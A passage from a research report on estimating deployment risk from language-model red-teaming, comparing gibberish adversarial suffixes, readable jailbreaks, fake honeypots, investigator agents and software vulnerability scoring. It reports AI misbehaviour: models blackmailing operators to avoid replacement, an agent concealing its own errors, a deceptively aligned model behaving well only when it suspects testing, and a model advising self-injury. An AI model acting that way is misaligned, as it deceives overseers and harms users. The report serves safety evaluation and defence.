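where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is the same calculation as for models A and B. An error rate of 1% means that the nearest mistake is only 2.33σ away. But an image made of 150,000 numbers typically moves by about 390σ when noise is added to all of them, because many small changes add up. The nearest mistake is therefore some 170 times closer than a typical noisy image, even though 99% of noisy images cause no trouble. Ford and colleagues found that real classifiers came fairly close to this relationship, and that training against adversarial examples also reduced errors in noise.

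For images, then, an artificial failure can predict the rate of a more common one, as long as the tester records how small a change caused it. Text has no agreed unit of distance, and results in HarmBench suggest that the effort needed to find a suffix is a poor substitute. The suffix search did poorly against the model trained to resist it, but PAIR still broke that model on nearly half of the requests.

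Random noise is itself artificial, and the results for natural changes are less encouraging. In 2020 Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*). Some conditions were synthetic, such as noise, simulated weather and adversarial changes. Others used real photographs from new sources, on which classifiers tend to be less accurate than on the original test photographs. More accurate classifiers usually did better under both kinds of condition, so Taori and colleagues compared each classifier's results with what its accuracy on the original test would predict. By that measure, robustness to synthetic changes rarely, if ever, carried over to the new photographs.

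Researchers should make the same correction for language models. More safety training tends to reduce failures on both suffixes and plain requests, which is enough to make the two correlate. Failures on suffixes help an estimate of deployment risk only if they predict something that failures on plain requests don't, and none of the comparisons above tested for that.

Classifiers improved on new photographs mainly when they were trained on larger and more varied collections of images. Hu and colleagues found something similar for text. Increasing the number of different fluent prompts per request in training from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of fluent attacks from 54% to 22%.

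## Gibberish triggers as evidence of a model's dispositions

Most of the experiments so far measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. A developer may worry more about harm that nobody requests, such as an agent hiding its own mistakes or acting to prevent its replacement. If a gibberish trigger were evidence of such a tendency, it would raise the estimate of R(likely inputs) even if nobody ever sent the trigger again.

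### Vulnerability and disposition

A model has a *vulnerability* if some input exists that makes it fail. It has a *disposition* to fail if it tends to fail across some range of situations without anyone pushing it to. In the notation used earlier, a vulnerability requires only one input x with a high elicitation probability e(x). The strength of a disposition is an average,

Σₓ D(x) · e(x),

where D is a distribution of situations that whoever claims the disposition has to name.

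Safety researchers often add that the model must be *trying* to do the harmful thing. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "propensity" to mean what models will try to do, as opposed to what they can do. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag (2026) calls for developers to assess propensities as well as capabilities before deploying the most advanced systems.

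Suppose two models process invoices. Model A handles ordinary invoices correctly, but a certain nonsense string in an invoice will, nine times out of ten, make it pay whatever account the invoice names. Model B's developer trained it against such strings, and none of them works on it. But about once in 10,000 invoices, model B makes an error and alters the records to hide it. A red team that tried only nonsense strings would recommend B, even though a million invoices without an attacker would produce about 100 failures from B and none from A.

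The source of the harmful aim also matters. An adversarial suffix is usually attached to a request that already contains the aim, so the model's compliance is little evidence of what it would do without such a request. It would be more worrying if an agent started moving money after receiving a line of nonsense, because nobody would have asked it to.

### The fake honeypot

Some researchers at AISI have described how a search can make a well-disposed model look badly disposed. They were considering plans for AI systems to do safety research, with one model designing experiments on other models and people checking the results. One such experiment is a honeypot, a staged situation meant to bring out misbehaviour in a model inclined to it.

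In the researchers' example, the model being tested is mostly aligned, meaning it generally tries to do what its developers intend, but it doesn't resist jailbreaks well. A second model runs the experiment, starting from a benign prompt and trying paraphrases and synonyms until the tested model misbehaves. The resulting scenario looks natural, but its exact wording would almost never occur in practice. The researchers call this a "fake honeypot" and regard it as invalid evidence. They add that fake honeypots are hard to rule out because reviewers would have to understand in detail how the search produced the scenario and what would make a honeypot realistic.

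Some invented numbers show why the search method matters. Suppose a scene can be worded in a billion natural ways. A well-disposed but fragile model misbehaves on ten of them, and a badly disposed model misbehaves on ten million, or 1%. If a tester picks one wording at random and the model misbehaves, that result is a million times likelier with the badly disposed model, so it is very strong evidence. Now suppose the tester uses an automated search that nearly always finds a failing wording if there is one. The search will nearly always report a failure for either model, so the failure is almost no evidence about which model the tester has, even though the transcript could be identical to the one from the random test.

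This example contains no gibberish, but readable text can be as unrealistic as nonsense, in that nobody will ever send it. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, ordinary rewording changed elicitation probabilities by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that a search over paraphrases would find many such triggers. Fluent triggers may mislead people even more than gibberish ones, because anyone who reads a transcript with a gibberish trigger can see that something is odd.

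In the comments, a reader asked why a jailbreak made of natural paraphrases wouldn't be realistic, given how close it is to a realistic prompt. The reply was that the jailbreak is real but might not be much evidence of "intentional misalignment by a model". The jailbreak is therefore a good reason to reject the model if the developer rejects every model that a jailbreak can defeat, but not if the developer would accept one with good intentions and imperfect defences.

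A team that suspects a fake honeypot can test the model again on random rewordings of the whole scene. In the example above, 300 new wordings would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure in the badly disposed model and practically no chance of producing one in the other. The new wordings should differ substantially from the one that failed, since similar wordings may share whatever peculiarity caused the failure.

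### The case that jailbreaks reveal misalignment

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* takes the opposite view. Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave well is pursuing some other objective, so its behaviour departs from what the developer intended when conditions change. Alignment by default is the hope that capable models will adopt human values fairly easily because their training data are full of them. The argument concerns only clear cases, such as requests for nerve agent recipes, and has four premises.

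1. The training signal points the right way, since nobody rewarded the model for answering such requests.
2. The model has read enough to know that answering is wrong, and apparently knows it even while answering.
3. Cheap tricks still get answers, such as putting the request in the past tense, translating it into Zulu or changing its encoding.
4. AI companies have had years to stop this and have strong commercial reasons to do so.

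The conclusion is that the model has learned narrow habits of refusing inputs like those in its training, but hasn't adopted the rule against helping people do serious harm. That rule is simple, so alignment by default should have worked for it if it worked anywhere.

The best reply in the comments is that fooling a model doesn't show that it has bad aims. In one well-known jailbreak, the user claims that their late grandmother used to recite the recipe for napalm at bedtime, and asks the model to recite it again. If the story were true, answering would do little further harm, because the user would already know the recipe. The model is gullible, but its moral reasoning is sound given that premise. The commenter adds that such stories would hardly work on a model that had learned no moral system.

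Another commenter objects that many jailbreaks don't make the model believe anything false, and that we would call someone unethical if they were talked into murder while fully aware that it was wrong. This is a fair objection to the grandmother reply as a general defence, since putting a request in the past tense, for example, doesn't tell the model anything false.

Gibberish doesn't fit either side's account well. A nonsense string contains no story, so the model hasn't been deceived in the ordinary sense. But premise 2 is also doubtful, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a suffix crowds out the signs that a request is harmful. If those signs don't reach the part of the computation that begins the reply, it is hard to argue that the model knowingly broke a rule. Anyone who uses a suffix as evidence of bad aims would need to show that the model still represents the request as harmful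 while it answers.

The tricks listed in the argument all use text that people can read or software can decode, and none uses a machine-composed suffix. They are also better evidence for the argument's conclusion than a suffix would be, because a model that had really learned the rule should apply it whatever the tense of the request. If a red team has already broken a model by phrasing requests in the past tense, it learns little more about the model's values by breaking it with gibberish.

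Another reply is that a language model can simulate many characters, and some jailbreaks replace the helpful assistant with a different one, so the assistant's own values may be fine. The defender of the original argument answers that the model as a whole must be safe, and that developers evidently haven't made the assistant dominant enough to withstand realistic attacks. This answer seems right for deployment risk, since users can be harmed whichever character responds. But how informative a gibberish trigger is about that risk depends on whether ordinary conversations can bring out the same character. The first commenter concedes that long emotional conversations with users in poor mental health can also shift the assistant's character.

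Jailbreaks count against the strong claim that safety training has given models a robust rule against helping people do harm. They don't measure how far a particular model falls short of that, because suffix searches with full access to the model succeed against almost all models, including ones that behave very differently from each other on plain requests.

### Failures that nobody requested

*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* separates three claims that people tend to run together when they discuss evidence of misalignment:

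- (A) The best current training is good enough that models won't take actions egregiously against their developers' intentions.
- (B) It isn't good enough, for whatever reason.
- (C) It isn't good enough, and the reason is one that theorists of AI risk predicted, such as that an AI with almost any goal has reason to avoid being shut down.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments put models in a contrived office scenario, where some of them blackmailed their human operators without being told to. The AISI researcher considers this strong evidence against claim A but grants that it doesn't help to choose between B and C, since a model might, for example, have been playing a role. Critics of the experiments replied that the scenario was too bizarre for anyone to know what the right behaviour was.

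A footnote excludes jailbreaks and honest mistakes from claim A, since neither concerns what the model is trying to do. Whether a failure can refute the claim therefore depends less on how strange the input is than on whether it includes a request for the harm. A suffix attached to a harmful request can't refute claim A, but a contrived scene can if the model misbehaves on its own initiative.

The same researcher proposes judging this kind of research by how accurately it predicts a model's behaviour in situations not used to build the prediction. This would be a good test of premise 4. A team could tell one forecaster about a model's gibberish failures, withhold them from another, and ask both to predict how often the model will misbehave in a new set of readable scenes. If the first forecaster were no more accurate, the gibberish failures would have added no information about the model's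 dispositions.

### A tiny probability of deliberate catastrophe

Very strange inputs might be the most useful kind for detecting a model that is *deceptively aligned*, meaning that it has harmful aims but pretends to be harmless while its developers train and test it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that avoids proposing a doomsday device during training but would get one built if it had the opportunity. Ordinary red teaming finds nothing because the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

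However, even if such a model is extremely good at recognising tests, some inputs should make it mistake a test for real deployment. A benign model has no such inputs. It also can't easily cause a catastrophe by accident, because a design for a doomsday device is far too complex to produce by chance. The deceptive model should therefore be much more likely to propose a catastrophe, even if both probabilities are minute.

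Suppose that over some very wide distribution of inputs, a deceptive model proposes a catastrophe once in 10⁹ inputs and a benign model does so once in 10¹⁸. A million tests would almost certainly find no such proposal from either model. But a method that estimated the probabilities without finding an example could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction and still distinguish the two models. ARC makes the general point that the estimates don't need to be accurate to expose a deceptive model.

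The test changes the probability that the model is deceptive, which goes into R multiplied by the harm a deceptive model would do on the inputs it will really receive. The probability of catastrophe under the test's own distribution doesn't go into R, as with any deliberately broad distribution. This is consistent with premise 2 but contradicts premise 4, because a failure on an input that nobody will ever send could be the best available evidence about what the model will do when it matters.

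ARC also suggests a different way of describing what a red team does. A red team is usually thought of as a search for particular inputs, but its procedure can equally be seen as a distribution over inputs, D. One can then ask for the probability that the procedure produces a catastrophe,

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

where M(x) is the action the model proposes for input x and C is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophe. This probability can be above zero even if the team has never found a failure. ARC hopes to estimate it from the model's internal structure, though its methods had yet to beat importance sampling in experiments when it published this proposal.

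ARC acknowledges several limits of the proposal that bear on gibberish. First, a distribution wide enough to include every possible input must include any catastrophic ones that exist, but these may be highly unrealistic and make up only a small part of the catastrophic inputs the model will receive in use. ARC still thinks that making a model safer on random inputs might make it somewhat safer in practice.

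The definition of catastrophe must also be narrow. ARC reserves the word for behaviour that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth, and would not apply it to a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. If the detector counted every rude or dangerous reply as a catastrophe, a benign model would constantly set it off by accident, and the detector could no longer distinguish the two models.

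Even with a demanding definition, the detector can make mistakes. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each proposed action, with extra time and permission to question the stronger model. Some harmless actions might look catastrophic to the weaker model, much as altered images fool image classifiers. Some inputs might lead a benign model to propose such actions, and gibberish seems particularly likely to. If random strings had this effect once in 10⁸ inputs, the false alarms would be ten times as common as the deceptive model's slips in the example above. The detector might also miss catastrophic actions that a deceptive model knows of but the weaker model has no chance of recognising.

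Finally, testers may be unable to produce the cue that would trigger a failure. The cue could be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts will be solved one day, or a prediction about society that the testers don't know how to make. No search will find such an input, and a distribution that the testers design may not give it a realistic probability. ARC hopes eventually to model future inputs as well as the AI system can, but it doesn't yet have a method for doing so.

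A deceptive model might also not need a cue. ARC notes that a model usually handles far more inputs in deployment than in training, so it could act harmfully at random with a small, constant probability. If that probability were one in a billion, the model would have a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests, but at a billion requests a day it would act harmfully about once a day. Because the behavior wouldn't depend on the input, gibberish and realistic prompts would be equally likely to reveal it.

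An ordinary adversarial suffix is still not evidence of deception, because a benign model with imperfect defences will also answer a harmful request when a suffix disables its refusals. ARC's argument applies to inputs, however odd, on which the model does something catastrophic without being asked to.

### Investigator agents

If strange inputs are hard to interpret, a red team can restrict its search to inputs that resemble what people write. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that would make another model give a chosen reply. They wanted to avoid the gibberish that suffix searches often find, partly because it is easy to detect.

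For a chosen reply y, the investigator writes prompts x with probability p_θ(x | y). The target model, m, gives the reply with probability p_m(y | x), which is an elicitation probability for that exact reply. Training tries to maximise the average, over the investigator's prompts, of

ln p_m(y | x) − β₁ · ln p_θ(x | y) + β₂ · ln p_m(x).

The first term rewards prompts that work. The second rewards variety, because it is larger when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The third rewards fluency, because p_m(x) is the probability that the target model assigns to the text of the prompt.

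When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best possible investigator writes each prompt x with a probability proportional to p_m(x) · p_m(y | x). By Bayes' rule, it therefore writes x with the probability that x was the prompt, given that the reply was y. If p_m(x) matched the deployment distribution, the investigator would produce failing prompts in the same proportions as deployment, which is what a red team needs. But p_m(x) is the probability that the target model assigns to the text x, which isn't the same as how often users send it. In one experiment, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to only 0.1, which favored likely prompts much less strongly than the ideal case does.

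The investigator model was first trained on a collection of prompts and the target model's replies to predict the prompt from the reply. It then wrote several prompts for each reply and was trained to prefer the ones that worked better. This tended to make it repeat one trick, such as asking the target to repeat the desired words. Further rounds of training penalised the prompts favoured in earlier rounds, and the investigator found new strategies, such as opening with a summary that led naturally to the reply.

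In a standard test against Llama 3.1 8B, the investigator's best prompt out of 25 succeeded for all 50 harmful requests. The same prompts worked on 98% of the requests against a larger Llama model and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers had started the investigator on WildChat, a collection of real conversations that might include jailbreaks written by people. When they started it on synthetic conversations instead, its success rate fell to zero against Claude and to 88% against the larger Llama model.

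These prompts are readable, but many are clearly jailbreaks. Several tell the model to play a villain and then give the forbidden answer. They show that the model is vulnerable to plain-language attacks, but an honest user would be almost as unlikely to type them as to type a gibberish suffix.

Two other experiments come closer to testing dispositions. In the first, Li and colleagues described 3,600 common misconceptions and trained the investigator to find prompts that would make the target endorse them. Given 25 attempts at each misconception, it succeeded for 85% of them. One prompt asked about the visual cues that matadors use to provoke a bull, and the target replied that the colour of the cape stimulates the animal to charge. A curious person could easily ask that question. Another prompt described turning into a vampire, and the target played along, which is a less alarming error.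 In the second experiment, the investigator elicited 81% of the aberrant behaviours that the researchers had taken from a manual of mental disorders.

### The propensity bound

Serious misbehaviour in response to ordinary prompts is very rare, and a search that rewards success gets no signal from prompts that never succeed. Transluce, the non-profit lab where some of the investigator researchers work, addressed this in its 2025 project *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. The project's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page introduces the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies match a description written in ordinary language. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that the method draws replies from a separate proposal model to give the search a smoother reward.

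The standard way to build a bound of this type starts with importance sampling over replies, which Angell and colleagues also used. Let s(y) be a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how well reply y fits the description, and let q(y | x) be the probability that the proposal model writes y. The target's average score on prompt x, S(x), is then the average of s(y) · p_m(y | x)/q(y | x) over the proposal model's replies. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

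ln S(x) ≥ Σ_y q(y | x) · [ln s(y) + ln p_m(y | x) − ln q(y | x)].

The right-hand side is an average over replies from the proposal model, which a developer can instruct or train to misbehave often. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour once in 10⁸ replies and another once in 10⁵. A hundred replies from the target to each prompt would almost certainly not include the behaviour, so the search would have no basis for choosing between them. The logarithms of the two probabilities are about −18.4 and −11.5. If the bound is about equally tight for both prompts, it will be higher for the second, and the search can select that prompt and try to improve it.

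The bound is exact when the proposal model produces the target's misbehaving replies in the same proportions as the target does. If the proposal model produces replies that the target would hardly ever write, the bound will be far too low. A low bound therefore can't certify that a prompt is safe, though a high one shows that the behaviour is common on that prompt.

Transluce used the method to train agents that write realistic prompts for models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. It found that some models encouraged self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary. In one case, the agent wrote as an anxious and depressed user asking what to do, and a Qwen model advised an act of self-injury. A person in that state could send such a message, and the scenario included no request for the model to do harm.

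The bound concerns the elicitation probability and doesn't give p(x). Schwettmann explains that these techniques find situations that might bring out a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. Transluce is building simulated users to help estimate that likelihood.

### Realistic searches and the selection problem

By July 2026, Transluce had published a catalogue of such behaviour, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 1,300 patterns in six openly available models, each produced by a single user prompt. One model made a sexual advance to someone who had asked how to clean kitchen grout, and another answered an English question about ethics in Russian. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies to their prompts, and others appeared consistently. If the prompts for one pattern made up one input in ten million and triggered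 the behaviour 1% of the time, a system with a billion inputs a day would average one failure a day from that pattern alone.

Those rates apply to prompts that a search selected, so fake honeypots remain possible. One of the two search methods evolved prompts towards the behaviour, much as in the AISI researchers' example. Sampling many replies to the same prompt measures its elicitation probability well, but it can't show whether slightly different wordings would also elicit the behaviour. The search can also find prompts whose replies the judge wrongly counts as the behaviour. An early version of the scoring rules for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin, and Chowdhury and colleagues used several rounds of human review to correct such errors.

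*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the selection problem by searching for *categories* of query instead of single prompts. One category, questions in Chinese about the future of technology that ask for a sequential list, was much more likely to produce claims that AI will rule humanity. For each category, a model trained on real queries writes many examples, and the category's score is the average across them, so one lucky wording can't raise it much. A separate filter measures how explicitly a query asks for bad behaviour, so that the search favours failures the user didn't request.

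Across seven models and 12 principles of conduct, the method found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. A category's contribution to the failure probability is also easier to estimate than a single prompt's, because a developer with chat logs can measure the category's share of deployment inputs. The contribution is that share multiplied by the category's average failure rate, the same product of k and s used earlier for kinds of gibberish.

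In a recent experiment, *BLOOM-WILT* compared how well a suffix search and realistic conversations bring out harm that the user doesn't request. It simulated 100 conversations per method with a small Qwen model and looked for encouragement of self-harm. A judge scored each transcript from 0 to 10, giving lower scores if the simulated user had directly told the model to misbehave, and the scores were converted to percentages.

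| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| Suffix search on the user's message | 31.7% |
| Best of several ordinary conversations | 51.0% |
| Revising the simulated user's strategy after each attempt | 66.2% |
| Steering the model's choice of words | 99.5% |

All the methods except the first used the same amount of computation. The suffix search did worse than repeating the conversation and keeping the worst result. A developer who wants to find this disposition would do better to use the computation to run more conversations.

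These suffixes came from a language model's predictions of how the message might continue, so they were less strange than the suffixes of 2023, and the table doesn't show what pure gibberish would reveal. *AuditBench* (2026) could be extended to test this. It compares sets of tools that an investigator agent uses to uncover hidden behaviours that researchers already know about. The tools include writing the start of the model's reply and altering its internal activity, and each set gets 16 attempts per model. Adding a gibberish search would show how often a nonsense string leads to the hidden behaviour and how often it only makes the model malfunction.

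## How findings are turned into risk ratings

Software security teams have long dealt with flaws that may never be exploited, and they usually rate how severe a flaw is separately from how likely anyone is to exploit it. AI developers have no settled method of this kind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) said that the field lacked a systematic way to turn tests of misuse safeguards into usable estimates of risk.

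A hypothetical finding shows how much the choice of method matters. A company offers a public chatbot but keeps the model's weights secret. Its red team, which has full access to the weights, searches for three days and finds a suffix of twenty unrelated word fragments. When a tester adds the suffix to any request for dangerous instructions, the model gives a useful answer 90% of the time. As far as the company knows, no outsider has the suffix, and it doesn't appear in the chat logs.

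### Severity scores and exploit predictions

Security researchers record publicly known software flaws in a catalogue called CVE, which gives each flaw its own number. Many organisations score these flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the US non-profit FIRST. The base score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, what the attack requires, and how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services. An organisation can adjust the score for known attacks and for the importance of its own systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that without these adjustments, the calculation assumes the highest severity for both.

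An unadjusted score therefore describes something close to the worst case. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that base scores measure severity, not risk, and warns against using them alone. In this report's notation, a base score is closer to the harm term h(x) than to R, but it can't substitute for h(x) because a flaw scored 8 doesn't necessarily do twice the harm of one scored 4.

In the chatbot, the suffix exposes no private data, changes no records and doesn't interrupt the service, so a strict assessor would give it a base score of 0, even if the answers helped somebody build a weapon. If the same model also processed invoices and a stranger could use the suffix to redirect payments, the score would probably fall in the "high" band, from 7.0 to 8.9. Neither score depends on whether the suffix is gibberish.

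The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) supplies the missing likelihood by estimating the probability that somebody will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes one version, a machine-learning model that more than 170 experts helped to design. It distinguished exploited flaws from the rest 82% better than earlier models. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, mentions evidence that about 12,000 flaws are exploited every month.

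The predictions depend on that evidence, and no comparable public evidence exists for gibberish triggers. EPSS covers only catalogued software flaws, so it wouldn't score the suffix. A similar system for triggers would presumably give the suffix a very low probability until somebody published it. Even a perfect EPSS score wouldn't be p(x), because EPSS counts a flaw as exploited whether attackers use it once in a month or a million times.

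### How many recorded flaws attackers use

The number of security flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025, according to the security company VulnCheck. Its count on 13 November was 100,222 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, Clubic). About 1.4% of flaws are exploited, a share VulnCheck describes as stable. Its catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for the year.

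The share of flaws that attackers exploit depends on who is counting, which weakens the support these figures seem to give for ignoring most of what a search finds. They suggest that attackers leave about 70 flaws alone for each one they use. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's analysts counted only 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August. The periods and definitions differ, but a nearly tenfold gap suggests that exploitation is hard to measure even in a field with decades of practice.

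The counts also show different trends. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps its own list of flaws that attackers have used. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose by 105% in a year while additions to CISA's list rose by 37%, so additions per published flaw fell by about a third. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* finds that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable counts for 2024 and 2025.

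So quick attacks didn't increase in proportion to the large increase in discovered flaws. Similarly, the risk doesn't double when a red team doubles its list of gibberish triggers by searching for longer.

Even when few flaws are exploited overall, particular ones can be exploited very quickly. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that, among attacks for which a working demonstration was public, 88% began within 48 hours of its publication. A developer that rated an unpublished trigger as harmless might have two days to revise that rating once the trigger is published.

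CISA (2026) now tells US government agencies to prioritize repairs by risk, based on four things: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in. The suffix would meet the conditions on access and automation but not the one on known attacks. It gives an attacker little control over the chatbot's systems but potentially a lot over the invoice processor. Agencies following CISA's approach would therefore probably rank it below the most urgent class but not dismiss it.

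### Where the comparison with software fails

An entry in the CVE catalogue refers to a flaw, not an input. Thousands of different malicious files may exploit the same programming mistake, and correcting it stops them all. The 350 gibberish failures in a red team's report are inputs, and nobody may know whether they have one underlying cause or 350. The 1.4% rate describes flaws, so it means very little to apply it to these inputs and estimate that attackers will use about five of them.

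A developer can usually repair a software flaw without touching the rest of the program, but blocking a gibberish string leaves similar triggers working. In the earlier example with 10¹⁵ equally likely triggers, blocking all 350 strings in the report would remove less than a trillionth of the total. Affecting many triggers at once would require a change to the model itself, such as the repair that weakens the strongest attention connections, and such a change can also affect ordinary answers. Blocking one string is worthwhile mainly when attackers are already copying it.

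Since October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have handled reports of low and medium severity in public, partly so that more people can help with the repairs. More than 90% of the reports they received in recent years fell below the "high" level. But a developer who handled gibberish triggers this way would be giving people working attacks, since an attacker only needs to copy the string.

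Software practice shows that a team can rate severity, likelihood and cost of repair separately, and change one rating without changing the others. But its likelihood ratings don't carry over to language models.

### Realistic attackers and whole systems

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the data company Scale AI, argues that much published research on red teaming addresses the wrong problems. It calls for red teams to test against the safety requirements of a particular product, imitate what real attackers might do, and examine the whole system, meaning the product together with its monitoring, engineering staff, users and surroundings. A product for novelists and one that teaches mathematics to children should be tested against different requirements, even if both run on the same model weights.

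Wang and colleagues would have a red team describe the attackers before judging the attack: how many malicious users there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can query it repeatedly. For a closed model, the researchers think realistic attacks should use a limited number of queries, because the company can ban users and repair weaknesses. A search that sends thousands of undisguised harmful requests would be unlikely to succeed.

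They argue that if anyone can download a model's weights, a realistic attacker should also be able to fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further. A few rounds of fine-tuning generally remove the safeguards. Someone who wants forbidden answers from their own copy of an open model therefore doesn't need a gibberish suffix, and a red team that finds one adds almost nothing to the known risk from that person.

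This argument holds for people who misuse their own copy of a model, but not for prompt injection. Suppose a business uses an open model to process invoices. An attacker can't fine-tune the copy that the business runs, but can download the same model, search for a trigger on that copy and hide it in an invoice. Full access to the weights and a gibberish trigger are both realistic in this case.

Wang and colleagues also recommend giving conversations priority over single messages, because models trained to resist attacks in one message remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several. Single-message attacks are also easier to filter, and the difficult ones seem to be isolated problems that developers can patch quickly. The claim about patching is doubtful for gibberish, because a search or a trained generator can produce so many suffixes. Quick patching would also be a reason to spend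 less time looking for such attacks, but not a reason to expect little harm from those already found.

By these standards, the invented suffix would get low priority in the chatbot because the red team needed the secret model weights to find it and it works in a single message. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that testing with full access can help a developer make a closed model more robust. They don't quantify any of this, so two teams could accept every recommendation and still disagree about how much the suffix should count.

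They also recommend testing safeguards both separately and together. If a filter and the model's own training reject the same inputs, having both may bring no benefit. The developer would need to report the suffix's success rate against the model alone and against the model behind its filter, or readers couldn't tell which layer had failed.

### What a scanner reports

Many companies get their ratings from automated scanners, whose attack success rates give every attempt the same weight. Suppose a scanner makes 1,000 attempts, 300 of them with a gibberish suffix that works 90% of the time. Those attempts add 27 percentage points to the overall success rate. If the scanner tries the suffix only once, that attempt adds about a tenth of a point, even though the model is just as vulnerable.

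Verdicts on individual attempts are also unreliable, as Erez and colleagues found with about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies from three models. In Garak, the scanner they tested, 82% of the built-in evaluators follow fixed rules, such as looking for particular words. Such evaluators can count a refusal as a successful attack because it doesn't use the expected phrases.

The scanner's evaluator and a language model acting as judge disagreed on 97% of the replies to one category of attack and 1.3% of the replies to another. A single margin of error for the whole scan would therefore be misleading, and a team would do better to report one for each category.

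Erez and colleagues then had a different language model check each verdict in several steps, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Replacing the evaluators in the unstable categories raised their estimated accuracy from 72% to 89%. An 11% error rate is still large compared with the failure rates that matter in deployment.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Laboratories sometimes base release decisions on what a model could help people do. Clymer and colleagues quote OpenAI and Anthropic statements from early 2025 that their models were close to capability levels that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic later activated such safeguards for a new model. Once a model reaches those levels, the safety of releasing it depends partly on how well its safeguards hold.

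Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could make the judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Their example concerns novices (people with little relevant expertise and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need. Red-team members try to get answers to these requests, and the developer records how many answers each member obtains and how long it takes. A response can receive partial credit, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). The developer adds time for banned accounts, which a separate team measures by trying to get around identity checks. The result is a curve showing how long it takes to evade the safeguards for any number of requests.

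The developer then estimates annual harm as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is their probability of success after time t. Safeguards change only p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to evade the safeguards for r requests, then

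p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q).

Attackers get the same chance of success as before, but it comes later, and some will have given up by then. The harm due to the assistant is R with the assistant deployed minus R without it.

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. An attacker needs 100 useful answers to have a 10% chance of success, and can use five answers a day. Nobody succeeds without the assistant. Readable jailbreaks take a day's work per answer. The gibberish suffix takes three days to find and then works on every request.

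| Situation | Days needed | Share of attackers who persist that long | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 80% | $80 million |
| Readable jailbreaks only | 120 | 5% | $5 million |
| Suffix that the developer never blocks | 23 | 75% | $75 million |
| Suffix blocked after a day, then a new three-day search | 80 | 12% | $12 million |

One gibberish string raises the estimate fifteenfold, although nobody has sent it yet, because it is what Clymer and colleagues call a universal jailbreak. They define this as a simple procedure that turns any request into one the model will answer as if it had no safeguards, whether or not people can read the rewritten request. A suffix that worked on only one of the 100 requests would not change the estimate, because the attacker could get that answer with one day's work anyway.

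The last row shows what quick patching achieves when triggers are plentiful. Each suffix lasts for five answers, so the attacker needs twenty searches. If later searches took three hours instead of three days, the total would fall to about 23 days and the patches would be nearly useless. The developer therefore needs to know how long it takes to find the next trigger, which a list of known triggers doesn't show.

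Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working after release and let it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is about to pass the limit, the developer would have a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one of their simulations, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly, but the risk took three months to reach the limit because harmful projects take time. A developer can respond to that kind of harm after a trigger becomes public, but a month would be far too long for an agent that can send money in a second.

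The calculation leaves out honest users and prompt injection, and Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to do serious harm. They call it a toy model and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think developers can make all of them cautious. Some inputs are also uncertain. For example, experts have to guess what share of would-be attackers would persist for 80 days.

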